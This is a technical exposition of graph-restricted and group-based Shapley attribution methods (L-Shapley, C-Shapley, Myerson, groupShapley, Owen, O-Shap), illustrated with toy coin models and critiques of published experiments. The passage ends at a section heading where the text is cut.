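*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (L for "local", C for "connected") introduced connected coalitions to feature attribution in 2018, mainly to make Shapley values faster to compute for text and images. One of its examples is a film review containing "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Scoring "not" requires knowing how it combines with "heartwarming" and "entertaining", while distant words matter less.

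Let N be the set of features within k edges of feature i, including i itself, and let n be their number. The L-Shapley score is feature i's ordinary Shapley value in a smaller game that only the members of N play:

L-Shapley scores feature i using only coalitions drawn from N, the set containing i and the features within a chosen distance of it in the graph. For every coalition T in N that contains i, it takes the difference v(T) − v(T without i), where v(T) is the value of the coalition. It multiplies each difference by (|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n!, where n is the number of features in N, and adds the results.

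Scoring all d features takes 2²ᵏ × d evaluations of the model on a line and 2^(4k²) × d on a grid of pixels. For k = 2, that is 16 evaluations per feature on a line and 65,536 on a grid. The number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of features but exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood.

C-Shapley also drops the disconnected coalitions inside the neighbourhood:

The C-Shapley score of feature i is the sum, over every connected subset U of N that contains i, of [ 2 / ( (|U| + 2)(|U| + 1)|U| ) ] × [ v(U) − v(U without i) ].

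When the graph is a line, the connected coalitions are unbroken stretches of words, and the number of evaluations is only on the order of k² × d. The restriction is also meant to keep the inputs realistic. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* notes that ordinary Shapley values require the model to score fragments such as "It not heartwarming", which rarely occur in real text, and proposes using "not heartwarming" instead.

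The weights come from the Myerson value, and we can derive them for any graph. Let the features enter in a random order, and look at the connected piece that feature i belongs to just after it enters. That piece is U exactly when the other members of U are already in and the outside features adjacent to U are not. Features further away make no difference. If U has b outside neighbours, the event depends on the order of |U| + b features. The other |U| − 1 members must come first in any order, then i, then the b neighbours in any order. The probability is

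(|U| − 1)! b! / (|U| + b)!

A stretch in the middle of a line has one neighbour on each side, so b = 2, and the formula reduces to the C-Shapley weight. For a stretch that touches one end of the line, b = 1 and the weight should be 1 / (|U|(|U| + 1)). For the whole line, b = 0 and the weight should be 1 / |U|.

Zhang and colleagues point out that *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* wrongly states its weight formula for graphs in general. They check it on a line of three features. For the first feature, the connected coalitions of one, two and three members should have weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1. The published formula gives 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30, which add up to 0.45. The corrected formula of Zhang and colleagues counts the edges that leave the coalition instead of the neighbours outside it, so it is also wrong when two edges lead to the same neighbour, as in a triangle.

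C-Shapley also differs from the Myerson value in what it subtracts. Taking "not" out of "is not heartwarming" leaves "is" and "heartwarming", which are disconnected. The Myerson value subtracts the sum of their separate values, while the C-Shapley formula, read literally, subtracts the value of the two words together. The two amounts are equal if disconnected pieces have additive effects on the model, and *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* states this assumption.

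### What the error bounds assume

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* includes two theorems about how far its scores can be from ordinary Shapley values. Unlike in our examples, v(S) in these theorems is the expected log-probability of the model's output Y given only the features in S. This value is conditional, so it doesn't involve impossible inputs. The theorems show when leaving out coalitions changes the scores little, but they don't show that it makes any input more realistic.

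The theorems measure leftover dependence by absolute mutual information,

Iₐ(X; Z) = the average of | log [ P(X, Z) / ( P(X) P(Z) ) ] |.

The absolute value stops positive and negative terms from cancelling. Both theorems limit how strongly feature i may depend on certain other features V once some features U are known. They impose the limit twice, without and with knowledge of the output:

Iₐ(Xᵢ; X_V | X_U) ≤ ε and Iₐ(Xᵢ; X_V | X_U, Y) ≤ ε.

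Suppose the neighbourhood of i contains a set S that includes i, and both limits hold for every subset U of S that excludes i and every set V outside S. Then, by Theorem 1, the L-Shapley score differs from the Shapley value by at most 4ε on average.

Theorem 2 bounds the average error of C-Shapley by 6ε under an additional condition. For each connected coalition in S that contains i, both limits must also hold, given the rest of the coalition, for any set V of outside features that have no edge to the coalition.

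The proofs bound how much i's contribution changes when the features in V join a coalition. The change equals a log-ratio measuring the dependence between i and V when Y is known, minus the same log-ratio when Y is unknown. Each log-ratio averages at most ε in size, so the change averages at most 2ε. The L-Shapley score and the full Shapley value are each within 2ε of a score computed on S alone, so they differ by at most 4ε. Replacing L-Shapley with C-Shapley adds another 2ε to the bound.

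Model B breaks the limit that involves the output. When X1 is the feature, X3 is V and nothing else is known, the first quantity is zero because the two coins are independent. But if we know that the output is 1, X1 and X3 must differ, so either one determines the other and the second quantity is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The bound is then at least 6 ln 2, or about 4.2 nats, while the total to divide among the features is only 0.69 nats. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees nothing useful about this model. Adding an edge between X2 and X3 to make the graph connected doesn't help, because X1 and X3 are still not adjacent.

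XOR is an extreme case, but the condition is demanding for ordinary models too. Suppose the output is yes or no, with a probability p of yes, and two features X and Z are independent once we know the output. A short calculation gives

P(x, z) − P(x) P(z) = p(1 − p) × [ P(x | yes) − P(x | no) ] × [ P(z | yes) − P(z | no) ].

If the features are also independent when we don't know the output, the left side is zero, so one of the brackets must always be zero. The feature in that bracket then carries no information about the output on its own. So two independent features can't meet both conditions with ε = 0 if each helps predict a yes-or-no output on its own. The bounds are useful when such features have weak effects, because ε can then be small.

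### Dependence graphs and interaction graphs

In Myerson's graph, missing edges mean that players who cannot reach each other cannot produce anything together. A missing edge in a dependence graph does not imply this for features, because the model always receives X1 and X3 together and can combine them in any way, whether or not they are related in the data.

A different kind of graph does justify admitting only connected coalitions. In game theory, a coalition's dividend is the part of its value that its smaller subsets don't account for. For two features, it is their interaction, w({i, j}) − w({i}) − w({j}). The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the coalition's members. According to *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), a game equals its graph-restricted version exactly when every disconnected coalition has a dividend of zero. The Myerson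 value then equals the Shapley value, so we can compute the Shapley value exactly by evaluating only connected coalitions.

An interaction graph has edges between features that the model combines, so every coalition with a nonzero dividend is connected. A dependence graph has edges between features that are related in the data. For Model B, the only edge in the interaction graph is X1–X3, and the only edge in the dependence graph is X1–X2. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* introduces its graph as showing interactions between features but proves its theorems from conditions on statistical dependence, which makes the two kinds of graph easy to confuse.

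The table shows the Myerson scores under several graphs. The correct scores are (0, 0, 0.5) for Model A, if we care about real data, and (1/4, 0, 1/4) for Model B.

| Edges in the graph | Scores, Model A | Scores, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | (5, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| X1–X2 (dependence) | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| X1–X3 (Model B's interaction) | (5, 0, 0.5) | (1/4, 0, 1/4) |
| X1–X2 and X2–X3 (a line) | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) |
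| all three | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/4, 0, 1/4) |

Comparing the first two rows for Model A shows Myerson's fairness at work: removing the edge X1–X2 raises both coins' scores by 2.5.

With the line as the graph, Model B's scores are efficient but misleading. The coalition {X1, X3} is disconnected, so its value is zero until X2 joins. The method then splits the credit for the interaction equally among all three features, and X2 gets its third only because of its position in the graph. A connected graph guarantees that the scores add up, but they can still credit features the model doesn't use. This matters for text, where part of the credit for an interaction between two distant words can go to the words between them.

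No choice of graph fixes Model A, because X1 scores at least 2.5 under all eight possible graphs on three features. A single feature is connected in every graph, and X1 alone already triggers the impossible pair. The interaction graph does no better, since the false effect of X1 and X2 also counts as an interaction under the marginal method. A correct interaction graph reproduces the ordinary Shapley scores with less computation, including any contribution from impossible inputs.

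### The 2018 experiments

The experiments in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* allowed each method four model evaluations per feature. Because of this limit, the tested version of C-Shapley fitted a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on stretches of up to four words, instead of using the formula above. L-Shapley could consider one neighbour on each side of a feature.

The text experiments used three neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90.1% accuracy, one sorted news articles into four topics with 90.09%, and one sorted questions and answers from Yahoo into ten topics with 70.84%. Each method ranked the words of 1,000 test documents. An explanation was considered better the further the log-odds of the predicted class fell when its top-ranked words were masked.

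L-Shapley did best on the film reviews, with LIME, KernelSHAP (a regression-based estimate of Shapley values) and C-Shapley slightly behind. L-Shapley and C-Shapley both beat the other methods on news. On the Yahoo texts, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and LIME came second, while L-Shapley did poorly. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* suggests that the network used on the Yahoo texts picks up longer phrases than L-Shapley could cover within its budget.

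The image experiments used one network that told handwritten 3s from 8s and another that told deer from horses. C-Shapley used square patches of up to 4 × 4 pixels. On both sets of images, it beat a method that samples random orderings, a method based on the network's gradients, and KernelSHAP. It was not compared with L-Shapley, which would have needed nearly 16,000 evaluations per image. The published version of *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* adds an evaluation with human judges.

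The results are decent evidence that focusing on nearby features works well when only a few model evaluations are possible. They provide much less evidence about impossible inputs, because all the methods replaced absent words with padding (the blank filler that makes short texts up to a fixed length) and absent pixels with the average pixel strength. A 325-word review, the average length in the film data, is nothing like a real review when everything except "not heartwarming" is padding, even though the phrase itself is good English. The theorems don't cover this set-up either, because they assume conditional values.

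The masking test has the same problem because it scores a ranking by the model's output on masked inputs. Suppose Model A subtracted 10 for the impossible pair instead of adding it. For the case (1, 1, 1), the marginal scores would be (−2.5, 2.5, 0.5), which wrongly rank X2 first. If the test masks a feature by setting it to 0, masking X2 creates the impossible pair and lowers the output by 10. Masking X3, the only feature that matters on real data, lowers it by 1, so the test would favour the wrong ranking.

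### When the graph is part of the input

Connected coalitions are used more with graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, so the graph doesn't have to be estimated from data. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. The network computes its prediction by repeatedly passing information between neighbouring nodes, so the edges give some indication of which nodes the model combines. Nodes outside a coalition can also be removed from the input, because the network accepts graphs of different sizes.

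Zhang and colleagues use this setting in GStarX, but replace the Myerson value with one by Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro, partly because of their objection to fairness. A connected coalition S and a neighbour j together create a surplus of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) − v({j}). The method adds a small share of each such surplus to the value of S, and gives a disconnected coalition the sum of its components' values. It repeats this until the values stop changing, and the final value of a single node is its score. Close neighbours therefore affect each other's scores more than distant nodes do.

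One example is a positive review that contains both "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour". Ordinary Shapley values include the coalition "not good", which makes "good" look less positive. In the parsed sentence, "not" is connected to "good" only through "bad", so GStarX never treats the two words alone as a coalition. It gives "good" a normalised score of 0.115, compared with 0.037 from GraphSVX, a method based on Shapley values.

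Zhang and colleagues tested GStarX on six datasets of molecules, texts and artificial graphs. An explanation scores well on their measure if removing the selected nodes lowers the predicted probability and keeping only those nodes preserves it. GStarX came first on four datasets and averaged 0.573. SubgraphX, which uses Shapley values, was the best of the five rivals and averaged 0.557. Most of that lead comes from MUTAG, which has only 20 test molecules. Over the other five datasets, GStarX averaged 0.564 and SubgraphX 0.563.

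Chemists attribute the mutations that molecules in MUTAG cause to nitro groups, each a nitrogen atom with two oxygens. In one example, GStarX selected only the oxygens, and the network gave those atoms by themselves a higher probability of being mutagenic than it gave the whole molecule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network needs only the oxygens. But a few unattached oxygen atoms are the kind of disconnected input that GStarX is designed to avoid when it computes its scores, so the high probability may reflect how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

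Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, make the case for connectedness explicitly in terms of realism: removing nodes freely can leave disconnected or "pathological" graphs that the network never saw in training. Their Myerson–Taylor index scores pairs of nodes as well as single ones. For nodes i and j, it averages the interaction

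w^G(T ∪ {i, j}) − w^G(T ∪ {i}) − w^G(T ∪ {j}) + w^G(T)

over the coalitions T of other nodes. They then search for several connected groups of nodes with strong interactions inside each group, whether these push the prediction up or down. Across ten datasets and three kinds of network, the method improved explanation accuracy by as much as 27.55% over the best alternative.

A connected piece of a molecule is probably closer to the training data than scattered atoms are, but cutting it out still breaks bonds, and a nitro group by itself is unlike the molecules the network learned from. An interaction index also doesn't recover interactions that the graph rules out. With the edge X1–X2, all of Model B's restricted values are zero, so the score for the pair X1 and X3 is zero too.

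Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) use the graph in *TN-SHAP-G* without restricting the coalitions. They evaluate the network on a sample of coalitions and fit a compact approximation of v for all coalitions. The approximation is a tensor network, which has one small array of numbers per node, linked along the edges of the input graph. Any interaction between distant nodes has to pass through the links between them, and each link has a limited capacity. Heidari and Rabusseau treat the choice between Shapley and Myerson values as a separate modelling choice.

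On molecules small enough for an exact calculation, their scores reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the true Shapley values with as few as 50 evaluations. The sampling methods they compared needed 10 to 100 times as many. Their method reduces evaluations more than it reduces time. In one comparison on 20 molecules, fitting the approximation and answering a single query took 198 seconds, against 12 for a rival method. Their method was faster on average only when the same molecule needed more than about 20 queries.

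This use of the graph is safer because its errors can be detected. If distant nodes interact strongly, the approximation fits badly, and checking it on coalitions outside the sample can reveal this. The Myerson value builds the assumption that distant nodes don't interact strongly into the scores themselves, where nothing reveals that it is wrong. But *TN-SHAP-G* doesn't address unrealistic inputs. Its experiments give absent nodes the average features, and the method accurately reproduces the Shapley values of the game this defines.

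### Dividing credit among AI agents

Teams of AI agents are closer to what Myerson had in mind, because the players communicate. Lu and colleagues studied teams of four or five language-model agents, sometimes with an orchestrator that assigned the work, on tasks in planning, office work, research and programming. In the centralised teams, every message passed through the orchestrator, so the graph is a star and any coalition without the orchestrator splits into single agents.

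Lu and colleagues compared the Myerson value with the Shapley value and the Owen value, which takes account of predefined groups. The rankings of the agents mostly agreed, with correlations from 0.76 to 1.0. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the Myerson and Shapley values are identical on a complete graph. In two of the four team structures every agent can communicate with every other, and Lu and colleagues also used a complete graph for teams whose agents don't communicate at all. The restriction could therefore make a difference only in the centralised teams.

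Leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time from the full team, had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley ranking and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. It did worse when agents were redundant, since removing either of two interchangeable agents changes little.

The definition of an agent's absence made more difference than the choice of coalitions. Lu and colleagues tried removing the agent, asking a language model to imagine the removal, replacing the agent's underlying model, and improving the agent's prompt. In centralised teams on a planning task set in Minecraft, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents that the team could not work without. Replacing the underlying model kept every role filled and spread the credit much more evenly.

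## Scoring groups of dependent features

Another way to keep dependent features together is to treat them as one player. If X1 and X2 form a group, every coalition contains both of the duplicated coins or neither, so the marginal method can't create the impossible pair. But the explanation then has only one score for both coins.

### The group game

Game theorists call this the quotient game. It starts from a partition, which puts every feature in exactly one group. The groups are the players, and the value of a set of groups is v of all the features in them. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the ordinary Shapley formula to this game. With G groups, the score of group g is

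φ_g = the sum, over every set T of other groups, of [ |T|! (G − |T| − 1)! / G! ] × [ v(T ∪ g) − v(T) ],

where |T| counts groups rather than features. The Shapley axioms still hold, with groups in place of features. The calculation is also much cheaper: for 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the sum falls by a factor of more than 10¹³.

The three coins can be grouped as {X1, X2} and {X3}. In Model A, adding the pair never changes the value and adding X3 always raises it by 0.5, so the pair scores 0 and X3 scores 0.5. In Model B, the group added first doesn't change the value and the group added second raises it by 0.5, so each group scores 0.25.

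The rule passes the first test because the two groups are independent blocks and every coalition in the game is clean. It also does better on the second test than the Myerson value, which gave Model B's interaction no credit.

But the scores don't show that Model B doesn't use X2, because a model that output X2 XOR X3 would get the same scores. Since X1 and X2 are exact copies, the two models never differ on real data, so the distinction doesn't matter to someone who cares only about such data. It might matter a great deal to an auditor, for instance if X2 recorded an applicant's race and X1 was something the bank may lawfully use.

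A group score can also hide effects that occur in real data. Suppose X1 and X2 agree only 90% of the time, and a model outputs 5·X1 − 5·X2 + X3. For the case (1, 1, 1), the marginal scores are (2.5, −2.5, 0.5), the same as Model A's. Here the two large scores reflect real effects, because the coins differ in 10% of real cases and the output then moves by 5. Yet the group score for the pair is 0, as it was for Model A. A group score of 0 can mean that the group's members have no effect on real data, or that their effects cancel in the case being explained.

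### Why grouping makes marginal scores more stable

When groups are independent, the present groups carry no information about the absent ones. Marginal and conditional group scores therefore agree, because it makes no difference whether we consider the present groups when filling in the absent ones. Miroshnikov and colleagues use this fact to address the instability of marginal scores.

Models that use dependent features differently can give nearly the same output on real data but very different marginal scores, as X1 + X2 + X3 and 2X1 + X3 did. Conditional scores can't differ by more than the outputs do. Because the two kinds of score agree for independent groups, the limit carries over to marginal group scores:

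the sum, over groups, of the mean squared difference between two models' scores ≤ the mean squared difference between their outputs on real data.

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a structure like Model B's. X1 and X2 were noisy, almost linear functions of one hidden quantity, X3 was independent of both, and the outcome was 3·X2·X3 plus a little noise. They trained two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and gradient boosting, on the same 25,000 cases. X1 had almost no effect on XGBoost's predictions but a large effect on those of gradient boosting.

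The root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs was only 0.09. By the same measure, their marginal scores differed by about 0.18 for X1 and 0.19 for X2, roughly twice as much. With X1 and X2 grouped, the scores differed by about 0.05 for each group.

In a second experiment, which produced larger gaps, Miroshnikov and colleagues trained five XGBoost models on data with different amounts of noise in X1 and X2 and compared each model with the true formula. All five had similar errors, between 0.056 and 0.071. For the model trained without that noise, the marginal scores of X1 were off by 0.67, because the model used X1 and X2 about equally while the true formula uses only X2. For the model trained with the most noise, those scores were off by 0.07. The group scores for the pair were off by 0.027 to 0.044 in all five models.

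The single-feature scores described each model correctly, even though they disagreed. Grouping removes the disagreement by leaving out which feature of the pair each model uses. This helps a bank that retrains its model every month and wants consistent explanations, but it hinders an inspector who needs to know whether the new model has started using a particular feature.

### When a group's score differs from its members' total

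Jullum and colleagues proved that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores under two conditions: the groups are independent, and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Model A meets both conditions on the three coins, and its marginal scores for X1 and X2 add up to the pair's score of 0.

Model B breaks the second condition because it combines X1 with X3. The marginal scores of X1 and X2 still sum to the pair's group score. But because X2 reveals X1, the conditional Shapley scores are (1/12, 1/12, 1/3), so X1 and X2 total 1/6, while the group game gives the pair 1/4. Miroshnikov and colleagues found the same mismatch for a model that multiplies X2 by X3.

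The mismatch arises because the Shapley value splits each coalition's dividend equally among its players, which are features in one game and groups in the other. If two members of one group interact with a single outside feature, the members together get two thirds of the dividend in the feature game, but their group gets half in the group game. The two calculations agree on any interaction that involves only one group, or the same number of features from each group it includes.

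Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, call such mismatches conflicts of attribution and use them to judge whether a group is a sensible unit. They break the model's output into AND interactions, which take effect only when all their members are present, and OR interactions, which take effect when any member is present. For example, in "It was raining cats and dogs outside", a model may have an AND interaction that takes effect only when all four words of "raining cats and dogs" are present.

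They then define a different score for a group S, which counts only interactions that contain the whole group:

φ(S) = the sum, over every set T that contains S, of ( |S| / |T| ) × [ AND effect of T + OR effect of T ].

The members' Shapley scores add up to this score plus a conflict term, which is the sum of the members' shares of all interactions that involve some but not all of the group. An interaction between an outside feature and one member of a pair causes a conflict under this score but not in the group game.

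In the coin example, Model B has a single interaction under marginal values, between X1 and X3. No interaction contains both X1 and X2, so Zheng and colleagues' score for that pair is 0, and all of the members' total of 1/4 is conflict. The score correctly indicates that the model doesn't treat X1 and X2 as a unit, but it would be a poor measure of the pair's influence.

Model A is a worse case because different decompositions give the pair opposite scores. One decomposition gives X1 an effect of 5 and the AND of X1 and X2 an effect of −5, so the pair scores −5. Another gives the OR of X1 and X2 an effect of 5 and X2 an effect of −5, so the pair scores 5. Zheng and colleagues choose the decomposition whose effects have the smallest total size, but these two tie, and neither score is close to the group game's 0.

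The decomposition is more useful as a check on groups. Zheng and colleagues take all the interactions that involve any feature in a group and measure what share of their strength comes from interactions that contain the whole group. They trained neural networks on 20 artificial functions with known interactions. The share averaged 0.948 for groups that the functions always used as a unit, 0.590 for groups sometimes used as a unit, and 0.013 for groups never used as a unit. In a language model trained to classify film reviews, it was 0.743 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which includes only half of the name "Blair Witch".

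A high share means that the model combines the features, which is a separate reason to group them, distinct from dependence in the data. For Model B, the group {X1, X3} would score high even though its features are independent, and {X1, X2} would score zero even though its features have to stay together to avoid impossible inputs.

### The Owen value

Group scores are often too coarse. For example, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. A reason that covers six variables may not help an applicant much. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives each feature its own score while still using the groups.

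The easiest way to picture it is again as a queue, but one in which the members of a group must stand next to each other. The Owen value averages each feature's contribution over all such orderings. For feature i in a group g with s members, and m groups in all, the score is

Owenᵢ = the sum, over every set R of other groups and every subset T of g without i, of

[ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |T|! (s − |T| − 1)! / s! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ],

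where Q contains all the features in the groups of R. The first weight comes from the order of the groups and the second from the order within group g.

The admissible coalitions are therefore those that split at most one group. With two pairs of features, {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, the Owen value uses 12 of the 16 coalitions and leaves out the four that take one feature from each pair. With ten pairs, it uses 11,264 of more than a million coalitions.

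The Owen value is useful when there are many groups of weakly dependent features. In the earlier example of ten weakly correlated pairs, it never splits more than one pair at a time, so the gap between marginal and conditional values is at most 0.15 instead of 0.49.

It doesn't help with strong dependence inside one group. For X1 in the three-coin example, the formula makes four comparisons, each with a weight of 1/4:

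| Comparison | Change, Model A | Change, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| {X1} with the empty coalition | 5 | 0 |
| {X1, X2} with {X2} | 0 | 0 |
| {X1, X3} with {X3} | 5 | 0.5 |
| {X1, X2, X3} with {X2, X3} | 0 | 0.5 |

X1 scores 2.5 in Model A and 1/4 in Model B. The comparisons for X2 are similar, while X3 can join only the empty coalition or the whole pair. The comparisons for the three features use all eight coalitions, including the four that produce impossible inputs. Model B gets the correct scores of (1/4, 0, 1/4), but Model A again gets (2.5, −2.5, 0.5). Dividing a group's score among its members requires splitting the group, which breaks the dependence again.

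The Owen value scores within each group add up to the group's score, which game theorists call the quotient game property. In Model A, 2.5 and −2.5 add up to 0. So the group totals are reliable when the groups are independent, even if the division within a group is an artefact of impossible inputs.

Other ways of dividing the group's score have the same property. Miroshnikov and colleagues also use the two-step Shapley value, which first scores each member in a game limited to its group. It then subtracts the group's value by itself from the group's score and divides the difference equally among the members. This needs fewer coalitions because it never combines part of one group with another group. The table compares the methods, all using the groups {X1, X2} and {X3}.

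| Method | Scores, Model A | Scores, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Owen, marginal | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/4, 0, 1/4) |
| Two-step Shapley, marginal | (2.5, −2.5, 0.5) | (1/8, 1/8, 1/4) |
| Owen, conditional | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1/8, 1/8, 1/4) |

None of the three methods gives correct results for both models, and two-step Shapley does worst on the coins. It still evaluates {X1} alone, which creates Model A's false effect, but it no longer evaluates {X1, X3}, which would show that Model B uses X1 rather than X2. Conditional values remove the false effect but give X2 half of the pair's credit.

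Even with these restrictions, exact calculation becomes slow when there are many groups or large ones. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues instead estimate marginal Owen scores by random sampling. Each draw picks a set of groups, a subset of the feature's own group, and a case that supplies the absent values. With K draws, computing time grows in proportion to K and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Sampling is faster, but the estimate converges to the same marginal score, including its false effects.

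### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by what they mean or by how strongly they depend on one another. In a second paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, they prefer grouping by meaning, because they think groups based on dependence often have no practical meaning and are hard to learn from. In their car insurance example, they group 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the track record group considerably raises the predicted risk of a claim.

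This is easy to understand, but groups that make sense to a reader may still depend on one another. A driver's age and job are probably related to the driver's record and car. Marginal filling-in would then combine one person's record with another person's age, creating some unrealistic inputs. Jullum and colleagues use conditional values, which avoid this if the estimates are good. But conditional values can hide a feature's influence when dependent features are in different groups. Suppose we put X1 in one group and X2 and X3 in another. In Model B, X2 reveals X1, so the second group gets the whole 0.5. X1 gets 0, even though the model uses it.

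Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by dependence, which they measure with the maximal information coefficient (MIC). Calculating it for two features involves laying a grid over their scatter plot, computing the mutual information between rows and columns, and dividing by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The MIC is the highest value that any grid gives. It lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if the two features are independent.

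Hierarchical clustering then groups the features. Each feature starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest dissimilarity. The dissimilarity between two clusters is the average of 1 − MIC over all pairs with one feature from each. Cutting the resulting tree at a dissimilarity threshold gives the groups.

In a simulation with seven features in three independent groups, an MIC threshold of 0.7 recovered the groups exactly. The same procedure with ordinary correlation found six groups, because it missed three nonlinear relationships (a square, a sine and a noisy circle). But like correlation, MIC compares only pairs of features, so it would miss the dependence among the three XOR bits.

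The SHAP library's partition explainer computes Owen values on a tree of features. For tabular data, the default tree comes from hierarchical clustering on correlations, which can miss the same curved relationships. The explainer needs no single threshold because it works down the tree, dividing each cluster's score between its branches until it reaches single features. At the lowest branches, it therefore has to separate the most strongly dependent features, as the Owen value separates X1 from X2.

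### How the grouping changes the scores

A small change in the grouping threshold can replace two large scores with one small one. Suppose again that X1 and X2 agree 90% of the time. Their MIC is 0.53, so their dissimilarity is 0.47. Miroshnikov and colleagues tried several thresholds on credit data, including 0.46, which would leave these coins separate, and 0.49, which would group them. Model A's extra 10 now occurs in 5% of real cases, which raises the model's average output to 1. For the case (1, 1, 1), the separate marginal scores are (2.25, −2.75, 0.5). With the coins grouped, the pair scores −0.5 and X3 still scores 0.5. The pair's score is sensible because this case lacks the extra 10, which adds 0.5 to the average.

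The next table returns to exact copies and shows the marginal group scores under every possible partition.

| Groups | Scores, Model A | Scores, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| {X1}, {X2}, {X3} | 2.5, −2.5, 0.5 | 1/4, 0, 1/4 |
| {X1, X2}, {X3} | 0, 0.5 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| {X1}, {X2, X3} | 2.5, −2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| {X1, X3}, {X2} | 3, −2.5 | 1/2, 0 |
| {X1, X2, X3} | 0.5 | 1/2 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, so the total can't be used to detect a bad partition. Only the second and last rows are correct for Model A, and the last shows only that the prediction is 0.5 above the average. For Model B, the partition {X1, X3} and {X2} is the most informative because it shows that X2 has no effect. But it separates the duplicated coins, and it works only because Model B doesn't behave differently on the impossible inputs this creates.

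Grouping changed the ranking in the credit data, which had 20 features after Miroshnikov and colleagues removed sex, marital status and age. A threshold of 0.49 gave 12 groups, one of which contained six monthly bill amounts. The applicant's credit limit ranked above each bill amount separately but below the six together. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who saw only one might misjudge whether bills or credit limits matter more to the model.

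They also compared two models trained on these data and found that group scores differed less between the models than individual scores did. But the total difference in group scores fell to about the difference in the models' outputs only at a threshold of 0.77. At lower thresholds the groups still depended on one another, so the guarantee for independent groups didn't apply. Raising the threshold made the groups more independent but left fewer of them, only six at 0.77, so the scores gave less detail.

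Scores from different partitions aren't comparable, even when all the features are independent. For example, suppose a model outputs the XOR of three fair, independent coins, and the output is 1. This is 0.5 above the average, and the whole difference comes from a three-way interaction, so each coin scores 1/6. Grouping the first two coins raises the third coin's score to 1/4, though the model is the same. With ten coins, grouping nine of them would raise the remaining coin's score from 0.05 to 0.25. Someone who wanted a feature to look unimportant could therefore leave the features it interacts with ungrouped.

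### O-Shap and image segments

For images, the groups are usually regions. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, criticise the SHAP library for cutting images along a rectangular grid, which can split an object or join part of it to the background. They also criticise SLIC, a common method that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. They want the tree of segments to satisfy what they call the positive T-property, which means that if the model recognises a dog in a segment, it should recognise one in any larger segment containing it.

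O-Shap finds edges in the image, treats each enclosed region as a segment, and then merges neighbouring segments with similar scores. A segment's score is the model's output when the average pixel value replaces everything outside that segment. O-Shap keeps merging until the whole image is one segment, usually after four or five levels, and then computes Owen values on the resulting tree. Zhou and colleagues calculate that arranging 50 features in a tree with levels of two, five and five reduces the number of evaluations from about 10¹⁵ to 4,096.

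The proof that the merging rule satisfies the T-property uses the average of the parts' scores as the merged segment's score. A neural network's score for the merged segment need not equal that average. For example, the network may give each half of a face a low score but the whole face a high one.

The rule also relies on unrealistic inputs, which grouping is supposed to avoid, since an isolated segment on a plain background looks nothing like a photograph. For Model A, if we use marginal values and let any two features merge, the single features' scores are 5.5 for X1, 0.5 for X2 and 1 for X3. The rule would merge X2 with X3 because their scores are closest, and leave X1 by itself. The model's response to impossible inputs thus leads to one of the wrong partitions in the table above.

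Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs in 50 categories with outlines of the objects. They compared O-Shap with six other methods, including SHAP and an earlier hierarchical version, h-SHAP. In the table, higher values are better, except for time.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
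| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| AUC | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap clearly leads on overlap with the outline. It also beats SHAP on the pointing game, which measures how much of the explanation falls on the target, but the lead is too small to mean much. It does worse than both SHAP and h-SHAP on bounding boxes and takes about five times as long as h-SHAP.

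These figures don't isolate the effect of the new segmentation rule. Zhou and colleagues compared it with grid and SLIC segments only by showing example images, so some of the improvement could come from using Owen values or from following edges. Explanations also score well on these measures if they highlight the object, whether or not the model relies on it. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would highlight the water and score badly.

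Their test on tabular data has a similar weakness. On census data, O-Shap's scores for different features were correlated in much the same way as the features themselves, and SHAP's were not. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an advantage of O-Shap. But a model may use only one of two correlated features, as Model B uses X1 but not X2. Its scores for the two features should then behave differently, and a method that made them move together would obscure the model's reliance on only one of them.

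## Closing coalitions under known rules between features

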